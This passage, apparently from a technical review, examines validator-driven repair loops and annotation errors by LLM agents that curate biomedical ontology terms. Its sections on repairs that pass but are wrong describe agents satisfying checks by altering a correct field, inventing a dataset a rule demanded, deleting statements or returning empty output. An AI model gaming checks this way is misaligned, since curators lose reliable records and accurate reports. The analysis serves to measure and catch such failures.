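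Untrained Qwen passed 47.7% of the stress set at the first attempt. As a rough estimate, if every attempt had the same chance of passing, whatever the term, five more attempts without feedback would leave 0.523^6, or 2.0%, of the records failing. The repair loop left 2.5%. On Disease Ontology 2024, the same calculation gives 9.0%, but the loop left 37.8%. Either some disease terms are much harder than others, or seeing the failed definition led the model to make similar mistakes again.

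The feedback may still have helped. Terms that fail once are probably harder than average, so fresh attempts at them would pass less than 47.7% of the time. A proper test would divide the failed records into three groups and allow the same number of retries for each. The agent would see the full error message for the first group, learn only that the record had failed for the second, and start afresh for the third.

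### Specific and generic messages

Orzechowski and colleagues ran part of such a test in their study of agents that query a protein database. When the curated ontology flagged an answer, the agent got one retry. The study compared two retry messages from the same point in the conversation: one identified the broken rule and the part of the query that broke it, and the other was "Please re-check your answer."

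| Message | Flagged wrong answers fixed | Flagged correct answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 28.3% | 1.0% |
| Generic | 20.2% | 0.2% |

About 99 of the flagged answers were wrong and 480 were correct. The specific message fixed 28 of the wrong answers and made 5 of the correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 23. The generic message fixed about 20 and made 1 wrong, for a net gain of 19, so most of the benefit came from asking the model to look again.

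In the preplanned comparison, which gives all seven models equal weight, the specific message improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points per flagged answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.2 to 3.1, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. The median retry used slightly more tokens with the specific message, about 66,000 compared with 61,000 for the generic one.

Messages about ontology terms may work better than the specific messages in the query test, most of which were false alarms. A message such as "HP:9999999 does not exist" is nearly always true and gives the agent something definite to look up.

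### When a retry does more harm than good

Whether a retry raises accuracy overall depends on five quantities:

- w, the share of answers that are wrong before the retry
- c, the catch rate
- f, the share of caught wrong answers that the retry fixes
- a, the false-alarm rate
- k, the share of falsely flagged answers that the retry makes wrong

Out of all answers, the check catches a share w·c that are wrong, and the retry fixes w·c·f. It also flags a share (1 − w)·a that are correct, and the retry spoils (1 − w)·a·k. The change in accuracy is therefore

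G = w·c·f − (1 − w)·a·k.

The table applies this to the rates Orzechowski and colleagues measured, assuming a quarter of the answers are wrong. The judge's f and k come from the published counts.

| Check | c | f | a | k | G, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology, specific message | 18.9% | 28.3% | 16.8% | 1.0% | +1.2 |
| Curated ontology, generic message | 18.9% | 20.2% | 16.8% | 0.2% | +0.9 |
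| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | +0.1 |
| Opus 5.5, version 1 | 6.7% | 11.4% | 3.2% | 24.2% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5, version 2 | 8.6% | 13.3% | 6.6% | 12.7% | −0.3 |
| Opus 5.5, version 3 | 43.4% | 30.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% | +2.2 |
| Language-model judge | 40.3% | 19% | 16.2% | 18% | −0.3 |

For the curated ontology, the first term is 0.25 × 0.189 × 0.283 = 1.34% and the second is 0.75 × 0.168 × 0.010 = 0.13%. The difference is a gain of about 1.2 percentage points. For the first of the ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, the terms are 0.19% and 0.58%, a loss of about 0.4 percentage points.

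The ranking does not follow the false-alarm rates. Version 1 had one of the lowest rates, but nearly a quarter of its false alarms led the agent to abandon a correct answer. Version 3 flagged 24.3% of correct answers and still gained the most, because the agents usually kept those answers and fixed almost a third of the wrong ones. Version 1's exact loss is uncertain because its figures come from only about 35 wrong and 91 correct flagged answers. Even so, a project that plans to use a check in a loop needs to measure how agents respond to its messages as well as how often it is right.

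Retries based on the judge's reasons fixed 40 wrong answers but made 83 correct ones wrong, even though the judge's flags were right almost twice as often as the curated ontology's. Agents abandoned about 18% of the correct answers that the judge criticised, compared with 1% of those that the curated ontology flagged. This may be because a fluent but mistaken objection persuades an agent more easily than a complaint about a domain rule does.

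Setting G to zero gives the share of wrong answers at which a retry breaks even:

w = a·k / (c·f + a·k)

This is about 3% for the curated ontology, 28% for the judge and 50% for version 1. Retries are therefore most likely to do harm when the agent is already accurate. The formula assumes that f and k stay the same as w changes. This may not hold, because a very accurate agent's remaining errors are probably harder to fix.

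The same loop can also raise accuracy on one database and lower it on another. When the prompt contained the data-derived ontology and the check used the curated one, a retry raised Qwen3.8's accuracy by 1.6 points on the protein database but lowered it by 3.8 points (interval −5.9 to −1.9) on a company's database.

#### False alarms at a gate that blocks

In the query test, an agent could resubmit a flagged answer unchanged, and the resubmitted answer was final. A validator that blocks merges flags an unchanged record again, so the agent cannot get the record merged without changing it.

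Sometimes the change is harmless, as when the agent replaces a synonym with the official label. But if the stored copy of the ontology lacks a new term, the agent can pass the check only by choosing a worse one, and k approaches 100%. With a quarter of records wrong and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this alone could raise the error rate by 0.75 × 0.02 × 1, or 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the gain from the curated ontology. A project can avoid much of this increase by letting the agent dispute a reported error and sending disputed records to a curator.

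### Repairs that pass but are wrong

A retry can replace an error the validator detects with one it misses. For example, when a term's identifier and label don't match, an agent may clear the mismatch by changing the one that was correct.

Suppose that each retry turns a flagged record into a correct one with probability g and into an undetected error with probability u. Otherwise the record fails again, with probability r = 1 − g − u. After n retries, the shares of the flagged records are:

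- correct: g × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = g(1 − r^n)/(g + u)
- wrong but accepted: u(1 − r^n)/(g + u)
- still flagged: r^n

Dividing the wrong accepted records by all the accepted ones cancels everything that depends on n. The share of repaired records that are wrong is u/(g + u), however many retries the loop allows. With g = 30% and u = 10%, it is one in four:

| Retries | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Still flagged |
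|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 69% | 23% | 8% |

The loop has reduced the error rate that the validator measures among these records from 100% to 8%, but the true rate is now 31%. Before the loop, the validator would have kept all of these records out of the database. Now 23% of them enter it with errors that the validator did not detect.

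The result depends on g, the chance of a correct repair, and u, the chance of an undetected error, staying constant across retries. If harder records have a lower g but the same u, records that pass on later retries are more likely to be wrong. When g and u are both 10%, for example, half of the records that pass are wrong. This is a reason to keep the number of retries small even when each one takes little compute.

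Few studies measure u, because someone has to compare the repaired records with the right answers. Feng and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence. On the stress set, the loop gave about 485 of the 973 terms a new definition that passed the lookup, yet the average word overlap between Qwen's definitions and the curated ones stayed at 0.307 (on a scale from 0 to 1). If the repairs had brought the definitions closer to the experts' wording, the average should have risen. Word overlap is a crude measure, but there is no sign in the text scores that the new definitions were more accurate.

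Passing the lookup was also a weak sign of quality before any repair. On the same set, 47.7% of untrained Qwen's records passed, but only 22.2% contained a statement that matched the curated ontology. More than half of the passing records therefore had no match. Some of their statements may be true but absent from the ontology, so this share is not an error rate.

A project can estimate u/(g + u) for its own data by storing the number of retries with each record and having a curator check a sample of repaired records. Comparing their error rate with that of a sample that passed on the first attempt would show whether repaired records need closer review.

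### Loops that stall

Some repair loops do not end by themselves. In *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne (2026) had agents turn two life insurance contracts into ontologies, using a model with about 30 billion parameters. A parser and a reasoner checked the result, and an agent tried to repair any errors, with a limit of 1,000 cycles. Successful runs most often passed without repair. In other runs, the agent took between 1 and about 50 slow cycles to fix a minor syntax error, or never fixed it and the researchers stopped the run by hand.

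The logs show how the agent got stuck. A parser reports the line at which it could no longer read the file, but the cause, such as a missing full stop, can be dozens of lines earlier. The agent had instructions to read 200 lines on either side of the reported line, but it kept rereading only a few. After each failed cycle, the system cleared the agent's record of its edits to save space and had it write a summary of what it had tried, but these summaries rarely got it unstuck. The agent then began to guess, filling the file with stray commas, semicolons and repeated statements.

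The paper's own illustration of a repair shows how easy this kind of mistake is. It starts with two declarations that have no punctuation between them:

```
ex:policyOwner     rdf:type  owl:Class
ex:premiumPayment  rdf:type  owl:Class .
```

In this format, a full stop ends the statements about one item, and a semicolon introduces another statement about the same item. The first line needs a full stop, but the printed correction adds a semicolon. A parser would then read `ex:premiumPayment` as a property of `ex:policyOwner` and fail again at `owl:Class`.

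Current frontier agents are unlikely to spend 50 cycles on a missing full stop, but they can get stuck in the same way on any error whose cause is far from where the validator reports it. DTScribe writes each error message into the file as a comment beside the flagged line. This helps when an agent has misspelled a name on that line, but it could keep the agent fixated there when the cause is elsewhere.

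A repeated error is a better signal to stop a repair loop than a high limit on attempts. If the validator returns the same error after two different revisions, the program can restore the version with the fewest errors and send it to a curator with a list of the attempted repairs. The loop also needs to run outside the agent's control, because the small models that Balhoff and Lapp ran on a laptop sometimes stopped before finishing their checks.

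Talukder and colleagues got better results from planning than from repair. They had one agent write out the intended classes and relations before another wrote the file. Language-model judges rated the structure of the resulting ontologies at 3.3 and 3.0 out of 5 for the two contracts, compared with 1.3 and 2.3 without the plan. Each score comes from a single run, and the version with planning also had an extra review step, but the researchers credit the plan for most of the improvement.

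### Repairs that add or delete content

A rule that requires a field encourages the agent to fill it. In *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models*, Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin (2026) built a database of machine-learning models that predict the properties of materials. A SHACL rule required every pretraining run to list at least one dataset, but the record for the model AlchemBERT listed none. A repair model added a dataset called mp_2022, and the validator then reported that the problem was solved.

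The addition may well be right, because the repair model had the original paper as well as the error report. But the rule would have accepted any dataset. The system normally requests a quotation or page reference with each extracted fact, and the added line, as printed, has neither. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that a record with no violations can still be incomplete or false. Their loop runs until no violations remain, so if a paper never named its dataset, the repair model could finish only by inventing one or removing the pretraining run. Permitting a value such as "not stated in the source" would let it finish without doing either.

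Other rules let a model pass by deleting statements. In the test by Feng and colleagues, a record passed if it had at least one statement and the program could resolve all of them. If a record had three good statements and a fourth with an unknown term, the model could pass by dropping the fourth or by writing a vaguer definition that yields a single safe statement, and either change would lower the error rate. The published results do not include the number of statements per record before and after repair, which would show how often this happened.

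A project can detect both problems by comparing the record before and after each retry. If the validator flagged one identifier, a revision that changes only that identifier and its label needs little review. A revision that removes a symptom, drops a quotation or adds a new claim should go to a curator, even if it passes every check.

### Loops that return nothing

Some systems discard the output when repair fails. *OntoLogX* (Cotti, Drago and colleagues, 2025) converts lines from computer logs into small graphs of linked facts that are easier to search for signs of an attack. The model has up to three attempts to correct an invalid graph, and if they all fail, the system returns an empty one. The researchers chose three because earlier trials had resolved most violations in the first one or two rounds.

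They scored the output by F1 against graphs that people had written for 50 log entries.

| Model | Non-empty graphs, without → with corrections | F1, without → with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0% → 94.8% | 0.00 → 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% → 100% | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3 Coder 32B | 100% → 100% | 0.46 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 0% | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Mistral Large produced usable graphs only when it received corrections. Corrections changed almost nothing for models that already produced valid graphs, because their remaining mistakes broke no rule and so triggered no correction. Llama 3.1 8B took more than four times as long with corrections and still returned nothing. Showing the models similar log entries with correct graphs improved accuracy much more, raising Claude Sonnet 4's F1 from 0.60 to 0.78 and Qwen3 Coder's from 0.46 to 0.69.

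An empty result keeps errors out of the database, but it can also make a loop look better than it is. Cotti and colleagues counted empty graphs as failures. A project that calculates its error rate only from the records it receives would miss them, and its rate would improve every time the agent returned an empty result. For untrained Qwen on Disease Ontology 2024, for example, all 117 definitions that came out of the loop had passed the lookup, but the other 71 terms had no usable definition.

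## Wrong annotations that pass every check

A term is valid if it exists in the ontology, is current, appears with its own label and belongs to a branch that the field allows. To be correct, it must also match the source's description of the patient, gene or animal in the record, and judging that requires reading the source.

### One sentence and five wrong terms

Suppose that an agent has to record a boy's symptoms from this invented sentence:

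> The boy had focal seizures but no ataxia, whereas mice with the same variant developed tremor.

The right HPO term is "Focal-onset seizure", for seizures that begin in one part of the brain. The agent could instead write any of these:

| Error | Term | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Seizure | True, but omits that the seizures were focal |
| Too narrow | Focal impaired awareness seizure | The sentence does not mention the boy's awareness |
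| Sibling | Generalized-onset seizure | A different kind of seizure with the same parent |
| Missed negation | Ataxia | The boy did not have it |
| Wrong species | Tremor | Only the mice had it |

All five are real terms for human symptoms, so each passes the existence, label and branch checks if the agent copies it correctly. Each can also pass the quotation check, because the agent can quote the whole sentence word for word beside it.

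The errors differ in severity. The broad term is true, because a boy with focal seizures does have seizures, but a search for patients with focal seizures would miss him. The other four terms add false or unsupported information.

A project can make some of these errors easier to detect by adding fields to the record. If the agent must state whether a symptom was present or absent, and in which species, a program can at least reject a mouse finding in a human record. But the agent fills in those fields from the same reading of the sentence, so it may get them wrong too. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* acknowledges that DisMech's fixed checks miss terms that are too broad or too narrow, terms that refer to a different thing with the same name, and findings that do not carry over from one species to another.

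Models may add unsupported detail because the annotations they learned from are detailed. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a model trained to write a protein's function from its sequence. The model's most common serious error was to write a well-formed, consistent annotation for a different protein. In other cases it got the main function right but added partner molecules or mechanisms that the curated entry lacks. Its errors were also biased towards the species most common in the training data, above all humans.

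### Scoring a near miss

Exact matching counts every wrong term as equally wrong, whether it is "Seizure" or "Tremor", which can make a tool look useless. When Born and colleagues scored only the first suggestion of Amazon's medical coding service, its F1 was 0.25%, but it rose to 22% when they accepted any of the top five. The first suggestion was often reasonable but broader or narrower than the reference term, such as "Adverse reaction" for "Adverse reaction to drug".

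Semantic similarity scores give partial credit according to how close two terms are in the ontology. Dahdul, Manda and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation of phenotypes using ontologies*, used four such measures, which the example above can illustrate with a simplified hierarchy:

```
phenotypic abnormality
  nervous system abnormality
    seizure
      focal-onset seizure
        focal impaired awareness seizure
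      generalized-onset seizure
    ataxia
    tremor
```

**Jaccard similarity** compares the broader terms that two terms have in common. If S(a) is the set containing term a and every term above it, then

J(a, b) = |S(a) ∩ S(b)| / |S(a) ∪ S(b)|.

"Focal-onset seizure" has four terms in its set and "seizure" has three, all of them shared, so the score is 3/4. The five wrong terms score as follows:

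| Term written | Jaccard similarity to "focal-onset seizure" |
|---|---|
| Focal impaired awareness seizure | 0.80 |
| Seizure | 0.75 |
| Generalized-onset seizure | 0.60 |
| Ataxia | 0.40 |
| Tremor | 0.40 |

The score measures distance in the hierarchy, not whether an annotation is correct. The unsupported narrow term scores higher than the correct broad one, and ataxia scores 0.40 although the boy did not have it.

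**Information content** gives more credit for sharing a rare ancestor than a common one. For a term t,

I(t) = −log p(t),

where p(t) is the share of all annotations in a collection that use t or a term below it. The similarity of two terms is the information content of their most informative shared ancestor, divided by the highest possible value. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 annotations, of which 100 are for some kind of seizure and 10 for some kind of focal-onset seizure. Focal and generalized seizures share the ancestor "seizure", so they score log(10)/log(1,000), or 0.33. An exact match on "focal-onset seizure" scores only 0.67, because the term is not unique in the collection. A score below 1 on this measure is therefore no proof of an error.

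**Partial precision** and **partial recall** cover sets of annotations. If the reference has X annotations r and the agent wrote Y annotations t, then

PP = (1/Y) Σ_j max_i J(r_i, t_j)

PR = (1/X) Σ_i max_j J(r_i, t_j).

Partial precision is the average similarity between each of the agent's annotations and its closest match in the reference. Partial recall is the average similarity between each reference annotation and its closest match among the agent's. If the agent writes both "focal-onset seizure" and "ataxia" for the boy, its partial recall is 1 and its partial precision is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Dahdul and colleagues calculated the other two measures from the best-matching pair only, so the same answer would score 1 on Jaccard similarity. Of the four measures, the false symptom lowers only partial precision.

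### Agents compared with trained curators

Balhoff and Lapp used these four measures to compare agents with human experts. The task came from comparative anatomy, where a character is a trait that varies between species and its states are the forms it takes. Dahdul and colleagues had drawn 29 characters at random from each of seven studies of vertebrates, from early sharks to mammals, giving 203 characters and 463 states in total. Each annotation names an anatomical entity and a quality. For a curved tooth, the entity might be a tooth crown that is part of an upper-jaw tooth, and the quality "recurved".

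Three trained curators had annotated all the characters independently and then agreed on a gold standard. Their independent annotations averaged 54% of the maximum Jaccard similarity with one another, and only 26% of the comparisons were exact matches. One curator might choose "circular" where another chose "subcircular". They also combined terms differently, and composed the entity for glands at the side of the pelvis in three ways.

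Balhoff and Lapp gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each session covered the 29 characters from one study. The agent had the original paper, the curators' annotation guide, four ontologies and a validator. The validator flagged identifiers it could not find, mismatched labels, obsolete terms, unbalanced brackets and faults in the table's structure.

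The researchers had used the first 50 characters to improve the instructions, so they compared the agents only on characters 51 to 203, which have 344 states. They counted an agent as within the human range if the 95% confidence interval of its score lay within one standard deviation of the curators' average. All five agents met this test on nearly every measure. The three Claude models clearly beat two of the three curators on Jaccard similarity, partial precision and partial recall, and at least matched them on information content. The best curator still scored highest, by a clear margin on Jaccard similarity and partial precision and by less on partial recall and information content. An older language-processing program, Semantic CharaParser, scored about half as high as the agents on Jaccard similarity.

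The three curators wrote the gold standard themselves, which probably favours their own earlier answers in the comparison. But the gold standard has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen it in training, which would favour them. With only three curators, the human range is a rough basis for comparison.

Dahdul and colleagues also tested the gold standard by asking the original studies' authors to rank the annotations without knowing who had made them. The gold standard had the best average rank, 2.55 out of 5, but the best curator was close behind at 2.62. These authors ranked the gold standard first for only 21 of 55 character states.

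#### The validator's own effect

The results do not show how much the validator contributed, because no group of agents worked without it. Balhoff and Lapp ran two rounds, repeating the work of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 after revising the instructions. Three of the scores rose modestly and information content fell slightly. In the revision, they told agents to read the paper first, gave them more guidance on finding and combining terms, made the validator part of a final correction step, and forbade them to delegate work to other agents. Any of these changes could explain the gains. The repeat also included the 50 characters that the researchers had used to improve the instructions.

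Balhoff and Lapp ran two smaller models on a laptop, qwen3-coder:30b and qwen3-coder-next. Both had the same validator, but neither completed an annotation run, although the newer one came much closer to usable output. To measure what the validator adds for the stronger models, a study would need to give the same agents identical instructions with and without it, and count invalid and unsuitable terms separately.

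### When the right term is missing

Sometimes an agent cannot choose the right term because the ontology lacks it. Missing terms were common in the anatomy task. While annotating the 203 characters, the human curators proposed terms they considered missing, and the public ontologies eventually gained 111 anatomical terms and 20 terms for qualities. The similarity of Semantic CharaParser's annotations to the gold standard rose by an average of 26% once it had the curators' additions. Balhoff and Lapp gave their agents ontologies that already contained these terms, so they did not test whether agents would notice a missing term.

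Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) did test this in *FLYAOC*. In their benchmark, agents annotate 100 fruit-fly genes using a library of 16,898 papers, and the results are compared with those of expert curators. For the missing-term test, the researchers hid some rare GO terms from the search tool and barred agents from writing the identifiers. The hidden terms accounted for 124 of the 770 gene-term pairs that the agents were supposed to find. For these, an agent could use another term or describe the concept in its own words.

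Zhang and colleagues scored the answers by semantic recall. For each term g in the reference set G, they took the most similar of the agent's 20 highest-ranked predictions, p, and averaged the results:

recall = Σ_g max_p sim(g, p) / |G|

The similarity is 1 for an exact match and falls as the terms get further apart in GO. A system of agents running on GPT-5-mini scored 55.4% on the available terms and 48.4% on the hidden ones. Much of the score on hidden terms came from answers that were parents or siblings of the hidden term, such as "heart development" when the answer was "adult heart development".

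An agent can get a respectable semantic score with very few exact answers. On the hidden terms, an agent could not give the right identifier, yet it scored only seven percentage points lower than on the others. The hidden terms were also rarer, so some of that gap may be due to their difficulty rather than their absence. In the main version of the benchmark, an agent that read no papers and used only memory and the ontology search scored 49.6% on GO terms, compared with 53.6% for the system that read up to 16 papers per gene.

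The agents were allowed to propose new concepts, and they wrote 49 descriptions of concepts for which they found no term. A language model then searched the full ontology, including the hidden terms, and matched 44 of the descriptions to a GO term. Only six matched a hidden target exactly, and the average similarity to the targets was 0.19, so the agents seldom proposed the concept that was missing.

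### How a rule can encourage the nearest term

A validator that accepts only existing terms can encourage wrong annotations. Suppose a paper describes the development of the adult heart and the ontology has only "heart development". The validator reports an error if the agent leaves the field empty or uses its own wording, but it passes the record if the agent enters "heart development" with the correct identifier. A repair loop reinforces the effect because the agent keeps getting errors until it enters an existing term. The finished record looks the same as one for a paper about heart development in general.

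An explicit "no suitable term" option gives the agent a valid way to report the gap:

```
phrase:        development of the adult heart
term:          no suitable term
nearest_term:  heart development
request:       a narrower term for the adult heart
```

The database can still use the nearest term in searches, but it no longer presents that term as an exact match. The project can send the request to the ontology's developers and update the record if they add the term. In the anatomy study, the developers could also reply that a suitable term already existed, or add the wording as a synonym.

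Lamarche and Zouag (2026), in *UMCR*, built this choice into a system for annotating medical text. For most phrases, an agent searches the ontology and can inspect the parents, children and siblings of a candidate term. It can take up to eight actions and must finish by committing to a term or unlinking the phrase, which leaves the phrase without a term. Agents made an average of 5.3 tool calls per phrase. Inspecting neighbouring terms matters because an agent that stops at the first plausible result has not checked whether a better term exists.

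If agents use the option of giving no term to avoid a difficult search, they will miss some correct terms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 phrases have no suitable term, and the agent would otherwise choose the right term for the other 900. If it uses the option for 60 of the 100 and, wrongly, for 5% of the 900, the number of unsuitable terms falls from 100 to 40. But 45 phrases that had a right term no longer get one, and a curator has 105 cases to read. A program can catch the most obvious misuses by checking whether the phrase is already the label or a synonym of an existing term.

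FlyAOC suggests that the harder problem is noticing that no existing term fits. Its agents could describe a missing concept, but they mostly used a similar existing term instead. Instructions could require the agent to read the definition of its chosen term and list anything in the source that the definition leaves out.

### How often the text does not support the term

Few studies separate unsupported terms from other errors. The most detailed breakdown covers a system that Liu, Nishida and colleagues built to label biomedical passages automatically (*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, 2026). The system used two older, small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. In a follow-up, *Understanding False Positives in Ontology-Grounded Concept Recognition*, they read 20 of the passages and examined all 104 GO terms that the system had assigned but the reference answers lacked.

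Eighteen of these were right. The experts who annotated the reference answers had either missed them or had no such term to use. For example, one passage describes how light-sensitive cells in the eye build their outer segment. The experts annotated it in 2010, but GO did not add a term for the organisation of that structure until 2011.

The other 86 terms were real errors, more than four per passage. The paper's percentages are shares of all 104 terms, so the table shows them recalculated as shares of the 86.

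| Error | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a limited observation as a broader process | 31 | 36% | "Animal organ development" for the passage about the outer segment |
| Adds a mechanism or cause that the text does not give | 28 | 33% | "Apoptotic process", a form of cell death, from the word "degeneration" |
| Reacts to a keyword | 11 | 13% | "Male gonad development" because the text mentions a testis |
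| Right concept at the wrong level of detail | 11 | 13% | "Photoreceptor cell development" for the passage about the outer segment |
| Different kind of concept | 5 | 6% | A memory process for a learning process |

More than two thirds of the errors came from reading too much into the text. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, say the main failure in fruit-fly annotation was choosing terms at the wrong level of detail. For the one gene they trace in full, the agent found two of eight GO terms exactly and came close on four more. For example, it chose "sarcomere" (a unit of muscle fibre) where curators had chosen "Z disc" (the boundary of that unit).

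The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies looked for different kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues searched for the agent's closest answer to each of the experts' terms, which reveals near misses, while Liu and colleagues examined the system's extra terms, which reveals unsupported additions. Both samples are small, and the fruit-fly claim rests on a case study without counts, so neither study gives a general error rate.

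Newer models also over-interpret evidence. *Benchmarking Agentic Large Language Models for Complex Protein-Set Functional Annotation* reports nine runs in which agents using Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 judged whether 73 groups of proteins were relevant to calcification, the process that hardens shells and skeletons. Every run covered all 73 groups, but the number rated highly relevant ranged from 0 to 12. The researchers kept three after auditing the evidence. Agents sometimes treated ordinary cell enzymes as part of the calcified material because of weak signs that the cell secretes them. Specialised tools made the agents' work easier to trace but did not eliminate such errors.

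### What a second reader catches

Like the language-model judge in Orzechowski and colleagues' query test, a second model can detect errors of meaning in annotations. Born and colleagues, for example, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter the output of their annotation software. One clinical note described a patient as "oriented x1", meaning aware of only one of person, place and time. The software assigned a term for a patient aware of all three, and Haiku removed it.

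But a second model can make the same mistakes as the first. The system that Liu and colleagues studied already included several such reviews. GPT-4o-mini classified each candidate term as relevant or not, looked for wrong and missing terms, and compared the results with a summary of the annotation guidelines. The system still produced the 86 unsupported terms. A stronger model might have removed more of them, but asking whether a term is "relevant" also encourages the error, since organ development is relevant to a passage about the eye even if the passage doesn't report it. A stricter check would ask the model which words in the passage state that the process took place.

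Reviewers also need the project's own rules, because projects differ on what to annotate. In Lamarche and Zouag's system, a final model call checks each phrase and term against a structured summary of the guidelines and gives a reason for any rejection. The agents use the same summary when they search. Using the summary instead of a one-sentence task description raised F1 by an average of 4 points across four datasets.

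Another approach is to compare the claim with facts outside the source. GeneAgent, built at the US National Institutes of Health, checks its own statements about sets of genes against expert-curated databases and marks each as supported, partly supported or refuted. This can expose a function assigned to the wrong gene. It is less useful for new findings, which those databases do not yet contain.

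Repeating the task can show which answers are unstable. In the protein study, two runs of the same set-up gave a group of proteins the same relevance rating between 34% and 74% of the time. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to send a case to an expert, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can misread a passage the same way every time.

Expert review remains the most direct test, but a verdict of "right" or "wrong" loses information. *Using Agentic AI to Review GO Standard Annotations* has separate categories for annotations that are too generic or indirect and for those that are valid but peripheral to what a gene does. If a reviewer annotates the passage afresh and compares terms, many acceptable answers will look wrong, because trained curators matched exactly only about a quarter of the time. Reviewers can avoid this by reading the quotation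 alongside the term's definition and neighbouring terms, then deciding whether the text supports the term and whether a better one exists.

The DisMech team does not do this for every annotation. On its website, the team describes human review as a gate for each set of changes, "not a line-by-line re-derivation of every assertion".
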